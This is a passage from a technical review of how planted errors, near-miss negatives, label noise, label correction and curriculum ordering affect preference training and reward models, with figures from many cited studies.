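The generator therefore gets the highest reward for a solution that reaches the wrong answer but still scores well with the reward model. In one example from the paper, the reward model gave a correct solution 3.21 points, a PNS solution 3.34 and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13. PNS solutions are hard negatives for a reward model almost by construction. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* uses them as rejected responses in DPO, with the policy's own correct solutions as the chosen ones. It doesn't retrain the reward model with them, which would have been the most useful experiment for the question here.

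(A safety project, *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), has a simpler way to train such a generator. It prompts for 3,000 flawed responses of five types, fine-tunes a model on them and samples more from that model, for a total of 18,654 pairs.)

The main experiment applied DPO to policies already trained with reinforcement learning (RL) on math problems. The table gives the average over five math and two science benchmarks. The paper prints lower averages because it divides the sum of the seven scores by eight.

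| Policy | RL only | Then sampled wrong answers | Then judge-guided wrong answers | Then PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 28.3 |

PNS was the only source of wrong answers that improved all three policies, but by just 0.3 to 0.6 points. The 2.03-point gain in the abstract matches the reported gap to a weaker baseline, in which the policy imitated wrong solutions after RL. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on four of the benchmarks and got worse on three. One of its largest gains, from 11.0 to 14.7 on the 2024 AIME exam, amounts to about one more problem out of 30.

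The ablations, which apply DPO directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are more informative than the main result. Before training, the model averaged 33.3 on the five math benchmarks. The full method raised this to 34.5, but removing the reward model's grade from the generator's reward lowered it to 32.3, below the untrained model. The generator was still rewarded mainly for wrong answers in that run, so the two runs differ mostly in how convincing those answers were. This is some of the best evidence that near-misses can be better negatives than cruder errors, though the difference is about 2 points and comes from one policy.

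Removing the requirement that the answer be wrong lowered the average to 27.0, more than 6 points below the untrained model, presumably because many of the rejected solutions were now correct. Relative to the full method, this drop was more than three times as large as the drop from removing the reward model's grade.

In every version of PNS, the chosen solutions come from the policy and the rejected ones from a separately trained generator, so the policy can lower the loss merely by avoiding the generator's stylistic habits. The paper doesn't test whether this happens.

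### Planted errors and natural ones

Even when an error injector produces the right mistakes, training on them can fail to prepare a model for its own mistakes. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to correct errors in multiplying four-digit numbers and in solving small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training examples contained planted errors, each followed by a sentence admitting the mistake and then the correct step. The models learned to predict the admission and the correction, but not the error.

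Supervised training on pairs with injected errors, with no preference pairs, worked poorly. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

Wu and colleagues then cut off solutions right after an error and let the models continue. The Qwen model acknowledged 94% of injected Sudoku errors but only 8% of natural errors, meaning those that a normally trained version of the same model had made. On multiplication, it acknowledged 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of injected ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it often wrote the same wrong step again.

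Unrealistic planted errors do not seem to explain this result, at least for multiplication. The researchers took 100 solutions with natural errors from each model and drew 10,000 planted errors for each faulty step. In at least 95% of cases, the planted errors included the exact natural one. But the errors occurred in different contexts. The injector chose steps at random, while a model makes errors where something about the problem misleads it, which may also keep it from detecting the error afterwards.

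The drop from 94% to 8% suggests that a reward model's accuracy on planted errors may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on natural ones. The risk is greatest when the reward model and the policy share a base model, because they may then miss the same errors. A reward model built on a different or stronger base might do better. The size of the drop probably doesn't apply to reward models, because the experiment used tiny tasks and asked models to interrupt their own work, which is harder than scoring someone else's answer.

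RISE and PNS show that planted errors can help even when they don't fully match the errors a model makes naturally. RISE has the policy insert errors into its own solutions, using types of error taken from model outputs, but it chooses which step to edit without regard to where the policy tends to fail. PNS solutions contain different kinds of mistakes from sampled wrong answers but worked better than those answers, so resemblance to natural errors is evidently not the only thing that makes a bad response useful. Using a language model to inject errors doesn't guarantee that they resemble natural ones. When Wu and colleagues tried it, the model often wrote that it was making a mistake or made an implausible one.

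### Why more errors helped in SeaPO

RISE and PNS favor errors that are hard to spot, while SeaPO got its best average from responses with many errors. Part of this disagreement is over what counts as a subtle error. Rao and colleagues classify RISE's errors as major, although each edit changes only about ten tokens. A single wrong number in a derivation is hard to notice but can make the whole solution wrong.

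The certainty of the labels probably explains more. In mathematics, almost any change to a number or symbol breaks the solution, and PNS can compare the final answer with the known one. UltraFeedback contains many kinds of requests, and a small edit to an essay or a piece of advice may do no harm, as with "75 °C" for the chicken. Asking for several errors makes it more likely that at least one makes the answer worse. If each attempted error does so 70% of the time, a single attempt leaves 30% of the copies mislabeled, while three independent attempts leave about 3%. The advantage of major over minor errors could come entirely from cleaner labels.

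Another result in *SeaPO* fits this account. The average was 70.2 when the 7-billion-parameter policy injected the errors itself, 66.4 when a 1.5-billion-parameter model did, and 71.0 when a 72-billion-parameter model did. Rao and colleagues attribute the drop with the smallest model to its weaker ability to introduce errors, but they didn't measure how many copies at each level were actually worse, so this explanation is a guess.

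A near-miss can also be wrong for one prompt and right for a similar one. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) calls such responses boundary failures. Using them only as rejected responses may teach the policy to avoid the text itself, so the method also pairs each one with a prompt it does satisfy and labels it as chosen for that prompt. SeaPO did not do this for its responses with minor errors.

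The training objective may have put minor errors at a further disadvantage. In DPO, the words before the first edit have the same probability in both responses, so they cancel out of the loss. KTO scores each response separately and lowers the probability of the whole damaged copy, including the sentences that were fine. Training on the original raises their probability again, but the two effects need not balance. Rao and colleagues tried DPO on their main mix of errors, where it averaged 69.4 against KTO's 70.2, but not on the four levels.

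The tasks differ as well. RISE and PNS train on math problems and test mainly on math. SeaPO's results on MATH don't contradict theirs, since models trained with minor errors scored highest there by a small margin. SeaPO's strongest evidence for using major errors comes from TruthfulQA, which neither RISE nor PNS used.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) compares sources of rejected responses for DPO while keeping the prompts, chosen responses, starting model, objective and training budget the same. The same design would allow a cleaner experiment on error severity. Researchers would also need to check that every damaged copy is worse than its original, because otherwise the severity levels would differ in label accuracy too.

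## How often the degraded response is not actually worse

An edit meant to make a response worse sometimes fails to do so. In published checks, the failure rate ranges from a few percent for mathematics and coding to about 40% for creative writing. A few percent of failures probably do little harm if they occur at random, but they do more harm when they are concentrated in near-miss pairs, where they are also hardest to find.

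### Four ways to get a wrong label

The edit may change nothing that matters, such as giving "75 °C" for a minimum of 74 °C. Sometimes the model makes no edit at all. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to plant errors in good answers to test language-model judges. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes described the right error in its explanation but returned an answer that didn't contain it.

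An edit can also fix one fault while introducing another. Suppose the answer about chicken gives the right temperature but also advises rinsing the raw bird, which spreads bacteria. A model told to make the answer less complete might delete the rinsing advice, which would make the answer better.

The degraded response can also be better than the original if the original was already wrong. If the original says 64 °C, the correct figure is 74 °C, and the edit happens to change 64 to 74, the label is backwards. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) gives some idea of how common faulty originals are. A language-model judge that consulted outside sources found a clear factual error in 11 of 40 synthetic training answers, although nobody confirmed its verdicts by hand. The share of mislabeled pairs should be much lower, because the label is wrong only if the edit happens to fall on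 the faulty claim. Otherwise the edit adds a second error, and the degraded copy is still worse.

Finally, the "error" may be a defensible alternative. Reversing cause and effect usually makes an economics answer false, but a short story can work just as well either way. For example, a lighthouse keeper could leave because the lamp failed, or the lamp could fail because the keeper left.

### Measured failure rates

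The most useful human check comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, which used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to make minimal edits. Each edit reverses cause and effect, omits a crucial detail, swaps one entity for a related one or inverts a logical condition. In one example, the edit introduces a severe but easily overlooked flaw by removing a condition from a database command, which then deletes every user account instead of only the inactive ones.

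Annotators checked 64 edited answers to hard prompts in subjects such as software, mathematics and logic puzzles. The edit made 59 of them invalid and failed in one. Two were borderline, and the annotators lacked the expertise to judge the other two. In creative writing, 13 of 32 edits failed. Because that sample is small, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 58%, but the difference from the hard prompts is too large to be due to chance.

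Results are better in formal mathematics. *FormalRx* (2026) plants errors in mathematical statements written in a formal language, and a human inspection found that 196 of 200 had the right error label. Most of the other four were borderline cases between two similar types of error. The table compares these results with checks from earlier sections.

| Planted flaws | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
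| Formal mathematical statements | people, 200 statements | 98% had the error that the label named |
| Tutor replies edited in one respect | two annotators, a sample | they agreed with 97% and 92% of the labels |
| Hard prompts | people, 64 copies | 92% worse, 2% not worse, 6% unclear |
| Creative writing | people, 32 copies | 59% worse, 41% not worse |
| SeaPO's general prompts | two language models | no requested error found in roughly 26% to 39% |
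| RM-Bench's factual questions | people, 519 prompts | 35% kept |

The last two rows are not exact failure rates. SeaPO's range is an estimate from judges that may have missed errors, and RM-Bench's annotators also dropped prompts whose original answer was wrong. Even so, failures seem to be rare when a question has one right answer and common when it has many.

A filter that removes few edits is weaker evidence that the edits worked than a human check is. *FLAWS* (2025) plants errors in scientific papers and filters out invalid ones, but the filter removes very few. This could mean that nearly all the errors are valid or that the filter misses the invalid ones. Human annotators also disagreed with each other in 11% of 285 cases about whether a language model had found the planted error.

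These checks group failures by task, not by severity. The nearest substitute is a comparison of similar and dissimilar pairs in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020). One of its tasks was to decide whether two Quora questions ask the same thing. The researchers assumed that the many unlabeled pairs in the dataset asked different things, then examined 100 of these pairs that their model classified as the same. The assumed label was wrong for 28% of the pairs with similar questions and 8% of the randomly combined pairs. These rates are much higher than those for the whole dataset because the model's answer differed from the label in every pair examined, but the ratio between the two rates suggests how quickly label errors can increase as the texts become more alike.

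### Hard negatives that were right answers

Search engineers met the same problem in dense retrieval, where a model converts queries and passages into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Training requires passages that don't answer the query. To get hard ones, engineers often take passages that the current system ranks highly but no annotator has marked as relevant.

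*RocketQA* (2020) checked the top-ranked unmarked passages for 100 questions by hand and found that about 70% were right answers or highly relevant. It then kept only the passages confidently rejected by a slower, more accurate model that reads the query and passage together. Training on the filtered passages improved the search system. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) lists scores on the MS MARCO search benchmark of 0.330 for an earlier system and 0.370 for RocketQA, though the two systems differ in more than the filter.

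A rate of 70% is far too high an estimate for planted flaws. Annotators of search data never look at most passages, so an unmarked passage may just be unread, whereas a planted flaw starts from a deliberate change. Selecting for difficulty does have the same effect on planted flaws, because a passage that answers the query and a degraded copy that isn't worse both look like very hard negatives. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes a compromise called SimANS, which samples passages of moderate similarity. These passages proved more informative and less likely to be right answers, which is consistent with FaceNet's use of semi-hard negatives.

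### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four public preference datasets after flipping a random share of the labels. They concluded that performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their original accuracy.

Those percentages overstate how robust the models were, because random guessing already scores 50%. A reward model that started at 65% accuracy and kept 79% of it would score about 51%. The lowest percentage is for Llama 2 7B trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, and that model may have learned very little from the damaged labels.

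A reward model can also lose confidence with little change in accuracy. Shen and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5 as they flipped more labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured this loss by training two reward models on HH-RLHF with increasing shares of swapped labels. The average score gap on test pairs halved at 16.3% swaps for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and at 32.6% for Gemma 2 2B (2 billion). Pairwise accuracy was much slower to fall. At 10% swaps, it had dropped by less than a point, although the model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels.

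Simple arithmetic predicts most of this. If the better response wins with probability p under the original labels, swapping a random share η of them changes the probability to

½ + (1 − 2η)(p − ½)

This stays above one half until η reaches 50%, so a model with enough data still ranks the pair correctly. But the score gap halves much sooner, at about η = 25% for nearly even pairs and at 15% for pairs with p = 0.95. DeBERTa's figure falls within this range. Gemma did better than the arithmetic predicts, perhaps because one pass through the data was too short for its score gaps to reach their full size.

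A smaller gap matters because other influences on the score stay the same size or grow. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. When the reward models were used to pick the best of up to 64 responses, the benefit of picking shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. The score of the selected response still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress.

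### Errors that gather among near-misses

Failed edits concentrate errors in the near-miss pairs, whereas random swaps spread them evenly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 9,000 blatant pairs with 0.5% wrong labels and 1,000 near-miss pairs with 40% wrong labels. About 4.5% of all labels are wrong, which looks harmless judging by the swapping experiments. But by the settling formula, the model learns a score gap of only 0.4 for the near-miss pairs, compared with 3.1 if the same number of errors were spread evenly. The blatant pairs don't correct this, and because they dominate any test set drawn from the same data, average accuracy barely changes.

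Wu also tested concentrated errors by swapping 30% of the labels in two ways. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left the score gap largely intact, but swapping them on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly eliminated it in both models. After the small-margin swaps, DeBERTa ranked 40% of the test pairs differently, almost as many as after random swaps of half the labels. This supports the worry about near-misses, but it's somewhat surprising. By the formula for the push, a wrong label has the most force on a pair the model would otherwise rank confidently, so swapping the clearest pairs should also do serious damage. The experiment is harsher than ordinary label noise because every label in the selected group was wrong.

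Random swaps may overstate the harm per mislabeled pair. A swap labels the worse response as better, whereas many failed edits, like "75 °C", produce two responses of equal quality, so the label only marks a difference that doesn't exist. But random swaps may also understate the harm of mislabeled pairs being concentrated in one place.

### When a model disagrees with the label

A model can help find mislabeled pairs by judging each pair, but most of the pairs where it disagrees with the label may be labeled correctly. Suppose 5% of 10,000 pairs are mislabeled, and the model correctly judges 90% of both the mislabeled and the correctly labeled pairs. It then disagrees with the label on 450 of the 500 mislabeled pairs and 950 of the 9,500 correctly labeled ones. Of these 1,400 pairs, 32% are mislabeled.

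Discarding the 1,400 pairs where the model disagrees with the label leaves 8,600 pairs, of which 0.6% are mislabeled, but it also removes the 950 valid pairs that this model gets wrong and could learn the most from. Keeping only the 1,400 disagreements, as an extreme search for hard negatives would, raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 32%. Crome's filter has a milder version of this problem. Reversing all 1,400 labels would correct 450 but make 950 wrong, which doubles the total number of wrong labels to 1,000.

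In general, most of the pairs on which the model and the label disagree are mislabeled only if the labels are wrong more often than the model is. The table repeats the calculation for other invented cases.

| Wrong labels | Model's accuracy | Disagreements that are mislabeled | Wrong labels left after discarding | Valid pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 33% | 0.02% | 2% |
| 5% | 90% | 32% | 0.6% | 10% |
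| 15% | 70% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 40% | 70% | 61% | 22% | 30% |

The lower rows resemble near-miss pairs, where labels are less reliable and the model judges less accurately. In these rows, discarding removes nearly a third of the valid pairs and still leaves many wrong labels. The real results could be worse, because the calculation assumes the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labeling mistakes. For example, the judging model may accept "75 °C" as an error for the same reason the editing model inserted it.

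Human reviewers can save labor by starting with the cases where a checking model most confidently disagrees with the label. In *FINER* (2026), which tests whether models notice false descriptions of images, a person inspects these cases ten at a time and stops when none of the ten is mislabeled. The researchers write new descriptions for the cases above the confidence level at which the inspection stopped, and keep the rest as hard but valid negatives. However, a batch of ten can easily miss an error rate of several percent.

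### Tests and second judges

A developer can check for some planted flaws without a judge by running a degraded program on unit tests, comparing the final answer of a math solution with the known one, or trying the database command on a small set of made-up accounts. If the original passes a test and the degraded copy fails it, that is strong evidence that the copy is worse. A copy that passes may still be worse, because the test can miss the flaw. The faulty rounding function from RM-Bench would pass any set of tests without a number ending in .5, and a math solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer.

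Even comparing the original and degraded texts character by character is worthwhile. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, ran a program on 50 sentences that replaced the first number in some and deliberately skipped others. The comparison caught all 20 unchanged copies at no cost. It can't tell whether a change matters, so a change to "75 °C" would pass.

The test followed an accident in Ballı's data. A five-token limit, meant for judges that reply with a single letter, had also applied to a model writing wrong answers in Turkish, and it cut many of those answers off after a few words. One judge then picked the right answer only 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English dataset. The result persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500 and disappeared once the limit was fixed. Reading the raw answers revealed the problem, and Ballı recommends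 reading 15 to 20 from each source before calculating any statistics. Reading that many should expose a broken procedure, but the sample is too small to measure an error rate of 5%.

For open-ended answers, developers mostly rely on a second judge, but a judge who knows the expected label may simply agree with it. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of responses and sometimes showed them the rejected response as though they had chosen it. In 91% of these cases they didn't object, and many defended a choice they had never made. When the experimenter argued for the response a language model had not chosen, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time.

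A judge that knows nothing about the edit has the opposite weakness of missing subtle flaws. In the tests by Doddapaneni and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo failed to prefer the original over a copy with a factual error in 42% of comparisons, even with one of the best prompts. When it scored the copy with the original as a reference answer, it missed only 11% of the errors. But the reference also made it too strict, and it withheld a perfect score from 37% of copies with harmless changes. If a tenth of a batch of factual edits were harmless, keeping only the copies that the judge with the reference marked down would lower that share to about 4%, but would also discard 11% of the real errors.

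Judges newer than GPT-4 Turbo have a similar weakness. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* had models repair the corrupted answers, with and without a hint about the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two repairs in 205 cases where only the one made with the hint had succeeded, and it preferred the successful repair in 55% of them. These pairs were harder to judge than an original and its edited copy, because the repairs also differed in other ways. When a judge was instead given the correct fix and only had to say whether a response contained it, its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators.

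The same experiments suggest that the second judge should be a different model from the one in training. Gemini 3 Flash judged repairs less accurately when it had trouble fixing the original error itself, picking the better of two repairs 72% of the time when it needed the hint and 88% of the time when it did not. A stronger judge also helps. In *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025), three people labeled 670 search results without seeing any model's verdict, and GPT-4o agreed with them substantially more often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini did.

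A reasonable compromise is to show the judge both versions in random order, with the changed words marked but without saying which version is the original, and to let the judge answer that neither is worse. This directs the judge to the differences without revealing which verdict the developer hopes for.

### Ties and corrected labels

If a judge finds that neither version is worse, the developer can discard the pair or label it as a tie. For a tie, the loss that Crome uses would pull the two scores together, which is right for "74 °C" and "75 °C" and might teach the model that the figure is a minimum. But a tie label needs better evidence than a single model's disagreement. Labeling all 1,400 disagreements in the earlier example as ties would train the model to ignore a real flaw in 950 pairs, whereas discarding them would not.

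Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, try to correct labels during training instead. The method, whose name stands for posterior label correction, is a variant of DPO. For each pair it calculates m, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, which is positive when the policy has moved toward the chosen response. It then subtracts a running average of m and divides by a running standard deviation to get z. A strongly negative z means that the policy disagrees with the label much more than it does for a typical pair. Three weights, scaled so that they add up to 1, determine what happens to the pair:

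| Treatment | Weight proportional to | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the label | e^(z/0.55) | −log σ(m) |
| Reverse it | e^(−z/0.55) | −log σ(−m) |
| Treat as a tie | e^(−\|z\|/1.15) | log(1 + e^\|m\|) |

Each weight also has a fixed starting factor, left out here. At z = −2, the weight for reversing the label is above 0.99 if the starting factors are equal. At z = 0, all three weights are one third, so the method falls back on the ordinary DPO loss. It also uses ordinary DPO for the first 7% of training, when the policy's preferences are not yet very informative.

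The next table gives win rates for a policy built on Qwen2.5-7B against ordinary DPO trained on the same labels, averaged over three benchmarks. ROPO is an earlier method that filters out suspicious pairs and makes the loss less sensitive to noise.

| Random flips added | ROPO, Nectar data | PLC-DPO, Nectar data | ROPO, ORPO-mix data | PLC-DPO, ORPO-mix data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 50.9 |
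| 20% | 56.5 | 56.5 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| 30% | 69.3 | 72.3 | 68.7 | 69.5 |

PLC-DPO makes no difference on these datasets without added noise but helps considerably when a fifth of the labels are wrong. ROPO does about as well with noisy labels, but it seriously hurt performance on the original Nectar data. In another test, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with PLC-DPO beat DPO trained on unflipped labels in 66.9%, 65.6%, 71.3% and 61.9% of comparisons when 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of its labels were flipped, respectively. The test used only 80 prompts, so the variation between noise rates means little, but the policy beat the clean baseline at every rate.

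Near-miss pairs are a harder case. Cho and colleagues also flipped labels among hard pairs and measured how often a flipped pair got a higher weight for reversal than an unflipped one. Guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.29 with 5% of labels flipped, 0.37 with 10% and 0.49 with 20%, and it passed 0.5 only at 30%. At realistic error rates, then, it tended to give flipped pairs less weight for reversal than unflipped ones. Some of the flipped pairs may have been mislabeled to begin with, in which case the flip corrected them. In a separate test with 20% flips, the score was 0.73.

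The tie treatment is also weak. When the researchers replaced 30% of the pairs with pairs of equally rated responses, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. But a policy trained on the original data gave these equally rated pairs an average tie weight of 0.094, barely above the 0.084 for other pairs. If the three starting factors are equal, the tie weight can never exceed one third, so either reversing or keeping the label always has at least as much weight.

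A reward model could use the same scheme with its score gap in place of m, but a model that can't yet distinguish "64 °C" from "75 °C" has no basis for correcting either label. The correction has to come from a test, a reference answer or a judge that is more accurate than the model in training.

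## Training from blatant to subtle flaws

A developer who has pairs at several levels of difficulty can use a curriculum, which trains on all of them in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. In published experiments, easy-to-hard training mostly beat random order, though often by only a few points where the comparison was fair. None of those experiments planted flaws of graded severity, and most of their "hard" pairs were two responses of similar quality rather than a response and a near-miss edit of it.

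### What the order could change

The argument for a curriculum is that the model can first learn which direction quality lies in from easy pairs, whose labels are nearly always right, and then refine its scores on subtle pairs. The expected push from a pair, σ(−Δ) − ε, where Δ is the score gap and ε is the share of wrong labels, supports this. At the start of training every gap is near zero, so the push is 0.49 for blatant pairs with 1% wrong labels and 0.35 for near-miss pairs with 15%. If the model also represents the responses in a blatant pair as ten times as far apart as those in a near-miss pair, the blatant pair moves the weights 14 times as much. Later, nearly all the remaining push comes from near-miss pairs.

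Shuffled training already provides part of this benefit, because blatant pairs dominate the early updates and contribute less as the model learns them. An explicit curriculum helps further mainly by keeping unreliable labels out of the early updates.

The argument against this order is that early, easy pairs may teach the reward model to rely on a spurious feature, which later pairs then have to correct. To see how this happens in the three-feature model, suppose training continues until near-miss pairs have raised the weight on correctness to 4, and the blatant pairs get the same amount of training whether they come first or last.

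| Order | Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Δ, correct against wrong but 3 units longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant, then near-miss | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Both kinds shuffled, in equal numbers | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Near-miss, then blatant | 4.1 | 0.2 | 3.5 |

As before, near-miss pairs leave the weight on length unchanged. When they come first, the model already scores the good answer in a blatant pair 4 points higher on correctness alone, so the blatant pairs produce only small updates and the weight on length changes little. In this example, training from blatant to subtle flaws works no better than shuffling, and the reverse order works better than both.

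The example assumes that the labels are perfect and that the model can find the subtle flaw from the start. Often neither assumption holds for real near-miss pairs, so experiments are needed to test whether the order helps. They need to compare the curriculum with the same pairs in random order. Otherwise, the curriculum may do better only because its pairs are cleaner or more varied.

### A reward model trained in four stages

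In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on blatant flaws before subtle ones. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the preference labels. They produced pairs of different difficulty by changing how they prompted for responses, and used a quarter of the prompts in each stage.

| Stage | Chosen response | Rejected response | Source of the label |
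|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contrastive | prompted to be good | prompted to be bad | the prompts |
| 2. Bridging | ordinary | prompted to be bad | the prompts |
| 3. Bridging | prompted to be good | ordinary | the prompts |
| 4. Random | ordinary | ordinary | Llama 3.3 70B picks the better one |

Training uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss throughout. The researchers ran experiments on harmlessness, helpfulness and summarizing Reddit posts, with base models of 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the policy's responses with the base model's on 1,000 samples.

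They checked the assumed labels only in the two bridging stages. For responses from the smallest model, Gemma 2B, GPT-4o confirmed the assumed ranking in 73% to 79% of pairs, depending on the task and the stage. It reversed the ranking in 11% to 15% and called the rest ties. It confirmed 83% to 92% for Llama 3 8B and 93% to 98% for Qwen2.5 32B. They counted only reversals as failures, but a tie is also a mislabeled pair, so 21% to 27% of Gemma's bridging labels were wrong by GPT-4o's judgment. As in SeaPO, larger models more reliably wrote worse responses when asked to.

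The labels are probably least reliable in the random stage. On human-labeled summaries, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people less often when those people were less sure of their choice. The contrastive stage should have cleaner labels, though the paper gives no figure for this.

The next table shows the policies' win rates, averaged over the three tasks. The first two rows each use only one kind of pair, and the total number of pairs is the same in every row.

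| Training pairs and order | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive pairs only | 82 | 85 | 89 |
| Random pairs only | 83 | 88 | 91 |
| Four stages, hard to easy | 79 | 81 | 89 |
| Four stages, shuffled | 84 | 86 | 90 |
| Four stages, easy to hard | 91 | 93 | 96 |

Easy-to-hard order beat shuffled order by 6 to 7 points and reversed order by 7 to 12. On human-labeled pairs, the two smaller reward models were also 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than reward models trained only on random pairs. The paper reports especially large gains on summaries that people had found hard to compare. However, it doesn't give reward-model accuracy for the different orders, so the evidence about order comes entirely from the policies.

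### Separating order from mixture

The 6 to 7 point difference probably overstates the effect of order, because the shuffled version reorders the four stages but keeps each one together as a block. A run might therefore begin with a block of the noisiest pairs or end with a block of the easiest, which doesn't happen when a developer shuffles individual pairs.

A fairer comparison comes from a baseline in which Lin, Li and colleagues used only random pairs but sorted them by difficulty during training. At each of four stages, the reward model scored the remaining pairs and trained on the quarter with the largest gaps. The "random pairs only" row above shows results for the same kind of pairs without sorting, so the difference is mostly due to order. Sorting raised the average win rate by 4.7 points for Gemma, 2.3 for Llama and 1.7 for Qwen. When an outside reward model with 70 billion parameters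 sorted the pairs, the changes were +4.0, −0.7 and 0. Individual win rates varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, so only the gain for Gemma, the smallest model, is reasonably convincing.

When the reward model sorted the four-stage mixture instead of random pairs alone, average win rates rose by a further 3.0, 3.0 and 1.7 points, which brought the final results close to those of the fixed four stages. A developer who can produce pairs of roughly known difficulty therefore doesn't seem to need to rank every pair, which requires repeatedly scoring the whole dataset.

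The intermediate stages seem to matter too. A version that moved gradually from contrastive to random pairs, without bridging pairs, averaged 86, 88 and 90, well below the full curriculum. But this version differed in its pairs as well as its transition, so the gap isn't due only to how smooth the transition was.

One variant is closer to planting flaws than the main method is. The model takes an ordinary response and writes a better and a worse version of it, which gives three responses in a known order of quality. With these triplets, the policies averaged 88, 90 and 93, about 3 to 4 points below the main curriculum. The researchers suggest that this is because responses derived from one another are less diverse. That is a real concern for edited pairs, but the researchers didn't measure diversity, and the variant's pairs also differ in difficulty from the main method's.

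None of this settles the objection about spurious features. GPT-4o's win rate doesn't adjust for length, so a curriculum that taught the reward model to overrate long answers could still look successful. A better test would be RM-Bench's hard comparisons, in which the wrong answer is longer or better formatted.

### Two kinds of difficulty

*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest shuffled control. It sorts pairs of responses by how far apart a judge scores them and by the complexity of the prompt. It estimates complexity by sampling ten responses to the prompt and measuring how much their perplexity (how improbable a text is under a language model) varies. These estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of prompt complexity and hardly any with the score gap, so they add information that the gap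 doesn't provide.

Splitting each axis into three levels gives nine groups of pairs. The paper compares four orders for working through them:

- **Prompt first** finishes all the pairs with simple prompts, from clear to ambiguous, before moving to more complex prompts.
- **Pair first** finishes all the clear pairs, from simple to complex prompts, before moving to more ambiguous pairs.
- **Sum, then prompt** adds the two difficulty levels and starts with the lowest total. Among groups with the same total, the one with simpler prompts comes first.
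- **Sum, then pair** does the same, but puts the group with clearer pairs first when totals are equal.

In the control, the researchers assigned pairs to the nine stages at random but otherwise kept the staged procedure. The table shows scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The policy was Llama 3 8B for UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5 7B for OpenAssistant, a dataset of human rankings.

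| Order | UltraFeedback | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.2 | 30.5 |
| Random stages | 34.5 | 29.5 |
| Clear to ambiguous pairs only | 38.5 | 33.2 |
| Prompt first | 39.2 | 34.5 |
| Pair first | 38.8 | 34.0 |
| Sum, then prompt | 40.5 | 36.2 |
| Sum, then pair | 41.2 | 35.8 |
| Self-paced | 41.8 | 36.5 |

Sorting by pair difficulty alone scored about 4 points higher than random stages on both datasets, and the better two-axis orders scored about 6 to 7 points higher. These gains are large relative to the standard deviations, which were roughly 1 point over five runs. Training in stages can't explain them, because random stages did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. It is unclear which of the two sum-based orders is better, since each scored higher on one dataset by less than a point.

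The self-paced version chooses the order during training. After each stage, it measures the loss on held-out pairs from every unused group and trains next on the group whose loss has just fallen the most. On UltraFeedback, it chose an order close to "sum, then pair" and scored only slightly higher than that fixed order, so a fixed order could provide most of the benefit.

Li and colleagues also flipped 20% of the labels. Ordinary DPO dropped 0.47 points on MT-Bench, a ten-point measure of conversation quality, while "sum, then pair" dropped 0.30. This fits the idea that a curriculum helps with noisy labels, but they don't report the same test for random stages.

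Their theoretical explanation is weaker than the experiment. They argue that ambiguous pairs destabilize training because the weight DPO gives them swings widely between 0 and 1. But that weight, σ(−Δ), is near 0.5 for a pair whose gap is near zero. The noise more likely comes from the labels.

The researchers lower the learning rate as training proceeds. Unless they reset it for each stage, the hardest pairs get the smallest steps, so part of the benefit of training in this order could also come from giving unreliable pairs less weight.

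### What to do with the closest pairs

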